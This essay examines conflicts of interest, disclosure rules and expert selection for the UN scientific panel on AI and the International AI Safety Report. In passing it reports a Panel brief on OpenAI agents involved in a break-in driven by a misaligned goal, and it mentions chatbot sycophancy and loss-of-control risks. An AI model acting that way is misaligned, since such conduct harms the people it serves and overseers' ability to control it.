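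Gnewuch and Ruas describe company-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that it cites other company-funded research more than expected. But they put the excess at only 2%, which is weak evidence of an echo chamber. They also found that company-funded papers cite newer work and fewer old papers. Companies may neglect older ideas, or they may just fund the fastest-moving parts of the field.

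One study found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. A panel that excluded everyone who had ever taken company money would therefore lose many of the people who study AI's harms.

None of these numbers shows that funding changed a result. Funding may affect which questions researchers ask more than what they find. Oweke writes that industry money has skewed AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. Even a completely independent author will therefore find much more research on making models faster than on how they affect schools.

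Tucker and colleagues argue that a panel's independence also depends on whose evidence it accepts. They point out that the Panel warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet the Panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its own claims about what AI can do. This evidence included benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks.

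The Panel can't avoid using evidence from AI developers, because often nobody else has any. But it could mark the references that developers wrote or funded, so that readers could see which findings would still be supported without them.

### Charities, grants and Bengio's several roles

Philanthropic money is harder to classify than a salary. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025. It began with nearly $30 million from donors including Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025). That August, LawZero (2025) announced a further grant from the Gates Foundation.

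LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without acting on its own. The UN Panel's first brief was about the dangers of AI that does act on its own, so a donor who read it might become more willing to fund LawZero. Under the IPCC's rules, Bengio's belief that such agents are dangerous would be a point of view, which calls for colleagues who disagree with him. The income of an organisation he runs is closer to a conflict of interest, though a mild one. He may well have founded LawZero because of what he already believed, and a grant to a non-profit doesn't make its co-president rich the way shares in a successful company could.

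Bengio's roles in Britain overlap more closely. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila in April 2025, without competition, because of Bengio's position as Chair of the Safety Report. The practical reason was that the report needed staff who answered to him, and Mila could employ them. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads. Some of the fund's £27 million came from industry, so LawZero may indirectly be receiving company money.

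A minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no part in choosing grants. That is an important safeguard, but the minister didn't say what interests the board's members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. Kahl argues that each institution checks its own decision, and that none has shown that it considered how the roles affect one another. He makes no allegation against Bengio. His argument is especially relevant to the Safety Report because the institute that runs the fund also helps run the report's secretariat.

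On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made the broader claim that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The headline named OpenAI and Anthropic.

A panel member may be tied to an AI company indirectly, through a donor who has supported both. Some donors gave money to OpenAI as charity, which was possible because it began as a non-profit, while others bought shares in AI companies. Only shareholders gain financially from a report that helps the company, and even they would need influence over a panel member to affect the text. A donor has that influence if they pay for most of a member's laboratory, but not if they once paid for a conference she attended.

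According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal, which means staying out of particular discussions. The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts", as Ahmed's headline put it, isn't an admission that anyone behaved badly. Any body that asks 40 prominent scientists about their ties will find some conflicts, and finding none would be more worrying. But unless the UN publishes who has to stay out of which discussions, readers can't judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

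### Who pays for the Panel

The Panel needs its own donors because the General Assembly gave it no new money. In February 2026 a reporter asked Guterres how the UN, which might run out of cash by July, could support the Panel. He replied that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

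The donors named so far are three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, and none is an AI company. But the resolution would allow AI companies to donate, because it encourages contributions from the private sector. It would not stop OpenAI from paying for members' travel to a meeting about the company, as long as the contribution was public.

The final resolution requires contributions to be public, which the early June 2025 version did not. Tucker and colleagues wanted more disclosed than the donors' names, and noted that the Panel hadn't separated money from help in kind. They also asked for a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policies to promote. The United Nations says the secretariat has an "enabling" role and doesn't direct the scientific work.

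The critics have ties too, and they declared them. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that had proposed the Panel, and the authors' laboratory receives grants from the European Union and Sweden's Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, yet it published criticism of a UN body for taking money from the same source. One article can't show that funding never affects what people publish, but this one is a good example of how little effort a useful disclosure takes.

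### Ties to a state

Ukraine's objection to the member Russia had nominated was about a tie to a government. According to UNRIC, Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and called this a potential conflict of interest.

Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member, has both a commercial tie and a government tie. His UN biography describes him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, a large bank that builds its own language models. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

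Guterres had promised that every member would be independent of any government, company or institution. Many members work for one, so the promise can only describe how they are supposed to act. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. If a state post disqualified members, these two would have to leave as well.

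The risk a member takes by contradicting their government matters more, and it is probably greater for a researcher in Moscow than for one in Canberra. A selection committee could hardly put that in a rule, because it would have to rank countries by how they treat their critics. Disclosure doesn't help much either, since everyone knew where Neznamov worked and Ukraine objected for that reason.

### What members have to declare

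International bodies differ in how much they ask their experts to disclose and how much of that they publish. Tucker and colleagues compared three of these bodies with the UN Panel. The table adds the European Commission's scientific panel on AI, whose rules are in an implementing regulation (EU, 2025).

| Body | What experts declare | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Their interests, on individual forms | Anyone, in a searchable database |
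| World Health Organization | Their interests, before meetings and reports | The body discloses them ahead of the work |
| IPCC | Current interests, on a form they update every year | The people who review the forms, except in rare cases where a conflict can't be resolved |
| UN Panel | All conflicts of interest, when they apply and while they serve | The resolution doesn't specify |
| EU scientific panel | Their interests, when they apply, before appointment and after any change | The AI Office, which can dismiss experts who break the rules |

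During the negotiations, governments made the UN Panel's disclosure rule stricter but may have narrowed its scope. The draft that the UN General Assembly considered in early June 2025 only encouraged disclosure, but it covered all "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. On 24 June the UN (2025) issued a version that required disclosure but dropped those three adjectives. This makes it slightly easier for a candidate who is sure that her shares don't affect her judgement to justify not disclosing them, although the rule still covers any interest that "may affect impartiality".

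Tucker and colleagues recommended the European Medicines Agency's approach, with an itemised declaration for every member. They argued that disclosure alone isn't enough and that the Panel also needs a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal. This seems right, because somebody has to decide what to do about the ties that members declare. The committee should include people from outside the Panel. Otherwise Panel members would be judging colleagues whose cooperation they need, and Bengio, as co-chair, might be asked to help judge ties much like his own.

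One argument for keeping disclosures confidential is that people may disclose more when only a committee will read them. Some good candidates may also refuse to publish their investments. The Panel could address most of these concerns by publishing the name of the company or donor and the type of tie, but not the amount.

The EU went furthest by requiring panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Its panel's advice can affect companies more directly and immediately than anything the UN Panel writes. According to the European Commission (2025), the EU panel's tasks include advising on which models pose a systemic risk. That classification brings extra legal duties, so an expert employed by a developer could save the company money by arguing for a lower one.

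The Commission still filled a panel of 60, including specialists in testing models. This weakens the claim that a technical panel needs company staff, although it doesn't show whether the panel would have been better with them. The word "independent" also needs interpreting. Bengio is a member, so the Commission evidently didn't think leading a non-profit that builds AI made him dependent on a provider.

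### Matching the remedy to the tie

People employed by companies that develop the leading general-purpose models usually serve best as reviewers. Recusal doesn't work well for them because their expertise and their conflicts of interest cover the same subjects. Nickel's research at Meta, for example, is on the alignment and governance of frontier AI. If he stayed out of every discussion in which Meta had an interest, the Panel would lose his advice on the subjects he knows best. As a reviewer, he could comment on all of these subjects, and the authors would decide which comments to accept.

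Companies that review a text can influence it without anyone knowing. If the Safety Report's writers published the companies' comments with their own replies, as the IPCC does, readers could see what changes each company asked for and whether the writers made them.

A strict ban would sometimes exclude people who are hard to replace, and Abebe Tadesse may be one of them. His laboratory works on problems including those of governments and non-profits in Africa, and few other members work on the continent. The IPCC's exception for authors who make a "unique contribution" would suit such cases if the UN published the conflict and its reasons for accepting it. The four current members, who have seats until February 2029, could leave the drafting on frontier models to others and comment on the drafts like any other reviewer.

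Shares are easier to deal with, because a member can sell them. Founders often can't sell theirs, but their interest may be narrow enough for recusal to work. Román Orús, for example, could stay out of passages on the market for quantum computing and AI, where his company operates, and still contribute to most of the report.

Panel members with research grants from companies should disclose them, and should recuse themselves when the panel assesses the work that the grant paid for. Excluding everyone with a grant would shrink the pool of experts too much, especially among people who study AI's effects on society. The same rules should apply to philanthropic funding, but members should also state whether the donor has a stake in an AI company, since that stake makes an ordinary charitable grant the kind of tie Ahmed described. Bengio could also let others draft any passage that compares LawZero's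 approach with rival approaches.

Ties to a state need a different remedy, because a government has an interest in nearly every chapter and recusal would leave the member with almost nothing to work on. The best protection is probably to include people from rival states and give none of them a veto, as the UN Panel already does. A rule barring serving officials, like the one Morse and colleagues proposed, would also help, but it wouldn't cover a manager at a state-owned bank.

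Tucker and colleagues thought that publishing the declarations was up to the member states and the UN secretariat. Panel members could each list their employers, shareholdings and funders on a personal website without waiting for either.

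## Whether the choice of experts changes which risks are assessed

Critics of the two AI bodies assume that the choice of experts changes which risks a panel assesses. They expect machine learning researchers to write about how models fail, and sociologists to write about the people those models harm. If any competent panel would assess the same risks, its members' disciplines, home countries and company ties would matter much less.

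Factors other than membership could also set a panel's agenda. Governments give a panel a mandate, which can exclude a subject no matter who the members are. The UN Panel, for example, is not allowed to assess military uses of AI, so its report could not have included a chapter on autonomous weapons. Authors can also only assess existing research, and they may write most about the subjects researchers have studied most. The chair may also decide what the panel covers.

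These explanations lead to different predictions. If the panel's members set the agenda, it should change when the members change but the mandate stays the same. If the agenda follows the existing research, the most studied subjects should get the most pages. If the chair sets it, reports with the same chair should cover similar risks. This is easy to check because Bengio has helped lead both bodies.

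### What the Safety Report dropped in 2026

The interim Safety Report that Bengio chaired in 2024 had chapters on 13 risks. By January 2025, when the UK government published the first full edition, the writing team had grown from 17 people to 30. That edition had chapters on the same 13 risks, and the 2026 edition had chapters on eight. The table gives the approximate length of each chapter, based on the page numbers in the contents of the two full editions.

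| Risk | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Influence and manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable models | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | none | 7 |
| Bias | 8 | none |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 | none |
| Market concentration | 5 | none |
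| Environment | 11 | none |
| Privacy | 5 | none |
| Copyright | 5 | none |
| Total | 87 | 51 |

The six subjects that lost their chapters had taken up 44% of the risk pages in 2025. The environment had the longest chapter, a page longer than the one on loss of control (situations where people can't reliably direct or stop an AI system).

Bengio wrote in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but he did not name anyone he had consulted. He argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for frontier risks because they are so uncertain, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN Panel. Bengio and his colleagues also cited the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments emphasised risks at the "frontier" of AI.

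The declaration can't explain the change by itself, because it also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, and Bengio had already produced two wider reports after it. The new factor was that the UN was setting up a body with a broader remit. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN Panel's terms.

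The change in membership may explain why some subjects disappeared, because 20 of the 33 writers were new and some of those who left had worked on those subjects. Emma Strubell is known for research on the energy it takes to train language models, and Deborah Raji for exposing bias in commercial facial recognition. But the subjects may have been cut before the writers were chosen, since an editor who had already cut the environment chapter would have little reason to rehire a specialist on energy use. The new team also had people who could have written about bias. Shalaleh Rismani, one of its four core writers, had co-written a taxonomy of the social harms of algorithms. Nearly all the senior advisers had also advised on the earlier, wider edition.

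A decision by Bengio, who had the final say on scope under the 2024 rules, explains the narrower scope better than the change of writers does. He had overseen the wider scope twice, so the decision doesn't seem to reflect a fixed preference. He was probably responding to the UN's plans.

The choice of writers may have mattered more in deciding which risks to include. The newest models, like older ones, can discriminate, but the report dropped its chapter on bias while keeping one on the labour market and adding one on human autonomy. Including job losses but not discrimination in a report on frontier risks was a judgement, and an author who studied discrimination might have disagreed with it.

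### What an Irish adviser changed

Ciarán Seoighe, a senior official at Ireland's research funding agency, was his government's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel for the first two versions of the Safety Report. He recorded a dissent in the interim report, objecting that it was too negative. He also objected that drafts contained too little about human rights.

Seoighe described the second objection in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025). He said experts in Ireland had been particularly vocal about AI's effect on fundamental rights, and "the team in the UK" had dealt with the complaint in later versions. He had wanted only a reference to the effect on individuals and their rights, and he called this "one small part" of the report.

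This is the clearest case of a named adviser changing the text of either body's reports, although the evidence is Seoighe's own account. The change was small, since the Irish objections affected the content of some risk chapters but the January 2025 edition added none to the 13 in the interim version.

One of Seoighe's objections would have made the report less gloomy, while the other added a kind of harm, so they don't reflect a single agenda either. He told Silicon Republic that he had acted as a conduit for Irish researchers, including Susan Leavy of University College Dublin. A government that nominates someone who works this way gets the views of whichever researchers that person consults.

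Leavy then joined the project. Seoighe, who described her as an AI ethicist, said she became part of the "core writing group", but the UK government listed her as a senior adviser. She still held that role when the 2026 edition dropped its chapter on bias. Advisers don't set the scope, and her presence among them evidently didn't keep the chapter in.

### How the UN Panel used its space

The main part of the UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 has eight general findings followed by seven short chapters on particular domains. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divided the 18 pages of domain chapters roughly as follows:

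| Domain | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | How models work, AI agents, possible futures |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Mostly benefits, and what they depend on |
| Economic implications | 1.5 | Productivity, jobs, who gains |
| Security, systems and environment | 2.5 | Hacking, deception, loss of control, energy use |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Persuasion, deepfakes, surveillance |
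| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 | Languages, AI companions, sexual abuse images |
| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | Testing, oversight of agents, open models |

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå considered the report lopsided because it emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the "distributed harms and structural inequalities" of existing systems in much less depth. They said this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They complained that readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because the Panel judged it important or because of who was on the Panel, though they didn't question the integrity of those prominent members.

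The page counts mostly contradict the first part of this claim. The two chapters on rights, information, culture and children total five pages. The chapter that covers loss of control is half that length, and over a page of it is about hacking. Of the eight general findings, three concern the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, and two concern information and human rights. The executive summary gives about as much space to present harms as to possible catastrophes.

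Tucker and colleagues have a better case on emphasis. The first finding, which follows a page of rising test scores, is that capabilities are outpacing measurement. On its website, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its central warning as being that safeguards can't keep pace with capabilities. The Panel also wrote that it had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. It didn't explain how it chose them, though an explanation would be useful even to readers who agree with the choices.

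The UN Panel's report covers only briefly the subjects that had just been dropped from the Safety Report. The 2025 Safety Report had 29 pages on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. In the UN Panel's report, the environment gets one bullet point and an entry in the list of evidence gaps, bias and privacy get a few short passages, and copyright gets little more than passing mentions. The Panel had very little time, and later reports may do better. For now, a government that reads both 2026 reports will probably learn less about AI's energy use than it would have from the 2025 Safety Report alone.

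### Whether the UN report mirrors its members

Parts of the text reflect the work and affiliations of individual members. An article that Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote is the source of a diagram in the box on why language models state falsehoods so fluently. The title of one of the eight findings includes "shared reality", a phrase Maria Ressa often uses. Another finding singles out children's rights, which Sonia Livingstone studies. The Panel's survey of open models includes GigaChat, a model from Andrei Neznamov's employer, Sberbank.

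The report seems to reflect the fields of the panel's members, including those who work on the harms that Tucker and colleagues thought the report had neglected. But these matches are weak evidence, because almost any subject will match the work of somebody on a panel of 40.

Subjects on which the UN Panel has no specialist are more informative. No member's biography mentions biosecurity, and the Panel gave biological weapons a few clauses and listed them among its evidence gaps. The 2026 Safety Report had seven pages on biological and chemical weapons, and its writers included two people who work on biosecurity, Richard Moulange and Nicole Wheeler. Bengio helped lead both reports, so the difference is hard to attribute to him. Some of the difference comes from length, since the UN Panel wrote briefly about everything. The environment is a counterexample, because the Panel has at least one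 environmental scientist but gave the subject a single point.

The chairs probably have more influence on what the public hears than on the text. In the press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". But their subjects overlapped. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa gave reporters the three headlines, which were that the pace isn't slowing, that power is concentrating and that control isn't guaranteed.

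Panel members may affect a consensus report most by keeping claims out of it. Ressa told reporters that the most contested findings had needed "the most evidence and the most negotiation", so the panel may have dropped a claim that several members doubted without readers knowing that anyone had made it.

The Panel says its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and it did this well for economics. It set out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply falling wages, and explained which assumptions account for the differences. In its finding on AI agents, however, it wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy, without mentioning that some researchers doubt this. Seoighe had told Silicon Republic that the timing of loss of control was one of the main disagreements among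 the Safety Report's experts, with some expecting it soon and others in decades.

Events can also override a panel's plans. Ressa said at the launch that members had discussed a thematic brief on children. Eleven weeks later the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, about OpenAI's agents and loss of control. The importance of that incident wasn't obvious to everyone. Bengio saw in it three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A panel of security engineers might have treated the break-in mainly as a failure of basic cybersecurity, which the brief calls the "default interpretation".

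### A definition of AI without designers

The choice of experts can affect both whether a panel covers a risk and how it describes that risk. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies AI and the humanities, argued in Tech Policy Press that the UN Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

He compared the UN Panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD wrote that an AI system works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023, but the EU restored "designed" in its AI Act in 2024. The UN Panel's definition refers only to systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of designers or objectives.

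Salvaggio thinks such wording affects whom governments hold responsible. The Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning that they flatter and agree with users. He objects that companies strengthened this tendency by training models on human ratings, and that executives then chose to release the models. He also points out that the Panel hardly mentions the workers who label training data, except to call labelled data a bottleneck. He attributes the definition partly to Bengio, whose warnings about extinction concern systems that act in ways their designers didn't foresee.

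Salvaggio is right about the definition, but other parts of the report hold people responsible. The Panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It called AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and said that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm, a line Salvaggio praises.

It is also doubtful that Bengio is to blame. The OECD had dropped "human-defined" more than two years before the Panel first met. At the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's article, Bengio told reporters that AI is not "some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives they can change.

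A better explanation may be that different members wrote different parts. The line about design decisions comes from the chapter on human rights, information and democracy, while the idea that AI "learns from experience" recurs in the chapter on AI science. The Panel had seven working groups and seven domain chapters, so separate groups probably drafted these two chapters. If so, the members' backgrounds affected how each chapter assigned responsibility, and it matters who wrote the definition because readers see it first.

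### What safety and ethics researchers publish

Roytburg and Miller found that researchers mostly work with others on their own side of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. A panel chair who asks safety researchers to recommend colleagues will therefore hear mostly about other safety researchers.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examines what AI safety and AI ethics researchers publish. Mírian Silva, with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model picked out possible safety and ethics papers, and a second, more detailed pass confirmed 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it exceeded the number of ethics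 papers for the first time.

Safety and ethics papers rely on different evidence. Automated measurements appeared in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in about 1% of safety papers and 10% of ethics papers, and audits appeared in 0.4% and 5%. A panel drawn only from safety research would know a lot about benchmarks but might have little experience judging field studies.

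Silva also reports that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The coding rules partly explain this gap. Silva defined ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups, and didn't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as such a harm.

The results on race are more useful for judging what a panel might miss. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities by name. Several papers at other venues or under other labels found that filters for toxic language, which developers use as a safety measure, harm people who speak African American English. These papers presented the finding as ethics research. A panel of safety specialists could assess the filters as a safeguard without learning of this harm.

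Silva interprets the pattern using the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern Western idea of the human was built by excluding Black people. The counts fit that interpretation, but also a simpler one, that researchers publish where reviewers know their subject.

The next table compares Silva's counts of papers on six subjects with the length of the matching chapters in the Safety Report. This is a rough test of whether the literature determines the report's priorities.

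| Subject | Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 8 | none |
| Privacy | 949 | 5 | none |
| Copyright, consent and provenance | 190 | 5 | none |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 | 11 | none |
| Control, scheming and deception | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 9 | 7 |

The 2026 edition kept biological weapons and dropped bias and privacy, even though more conference papers are about bias and privacy. Even in the 2025 edition, the number of pages on a risk had little to do with the number of papers about it.

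The categories don't match the chapters exactly. Silva gave each paper one main subject, so many of the 761 papers on interpretability (how models work internally) may also be relevant to loss of control. The labels also contain errors. Two language models agreed on 98% of papers when choosing which to keep at the first stage, but their agreement on which to confirm was only moderate after Silva corrected for chance. Errors of that size can't explain a gap between 1,778 papers and one.

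The main limitation is that Silva left out journals, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of the work on biological misuse. The Safety Report had to draw on sources beyond these conferences to have enough evidence for seven pages. But people tend to look for evidence in places they already know, so the literature may affect a panel's agenda mainly through what its members have read.

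### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Comparing editions of the published reports can't show whether the choice of experts changed which risks were assessed, because the scope and the available research changed along with the writers. The UN will have a similar problem in 2029, because even if it appoints new panel members under the same mandate, they will be assessing different AI systems.

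An experiment could vary the mix of experts while holding their mandate, reading, time and page limit constant. The organisers could recruit 64 researchers, half from safety and half from ethics and the social sciences, and put them into eight groups of eight. Four groups would have six safety researchers and two others, and the other four would have the reverse. Every group would get the same mandate, the same library of 300 papers, and two days to choose eight risks and divide 50 pages among them.

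Several groups of each kind are necessary because any two groups will differ by chance. If composition made no difference, and no two groups chose the same number of pages, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that all four safety-heavy groups would give loss of control more pages than any of the four other groups. If the page counts of the two kinds of group overlapped a lot, composition would matter less than critics think.

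The same experiment could test the other explanations. The organisers could randomly assign safety researchers to chair half the groups of each kind, then check whether groups with similar chairs made similar choices. On the second afternoon, they could narrow every group's mandate to "emerging risks" and see which subjects each group dropped. This would show whether the members affect how a panel interprets its mandate, as they may have when the Safety Report kept jobs as a subject but dropped bias.

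Real panels find their own sources, and the shared library would hide how that affects their plans. In a final round, each group could add 30 papers of its choice and revise its plan. If the groups' plans were similar before this round but differed after it, their members would be changing the agenda through the research they already knew.
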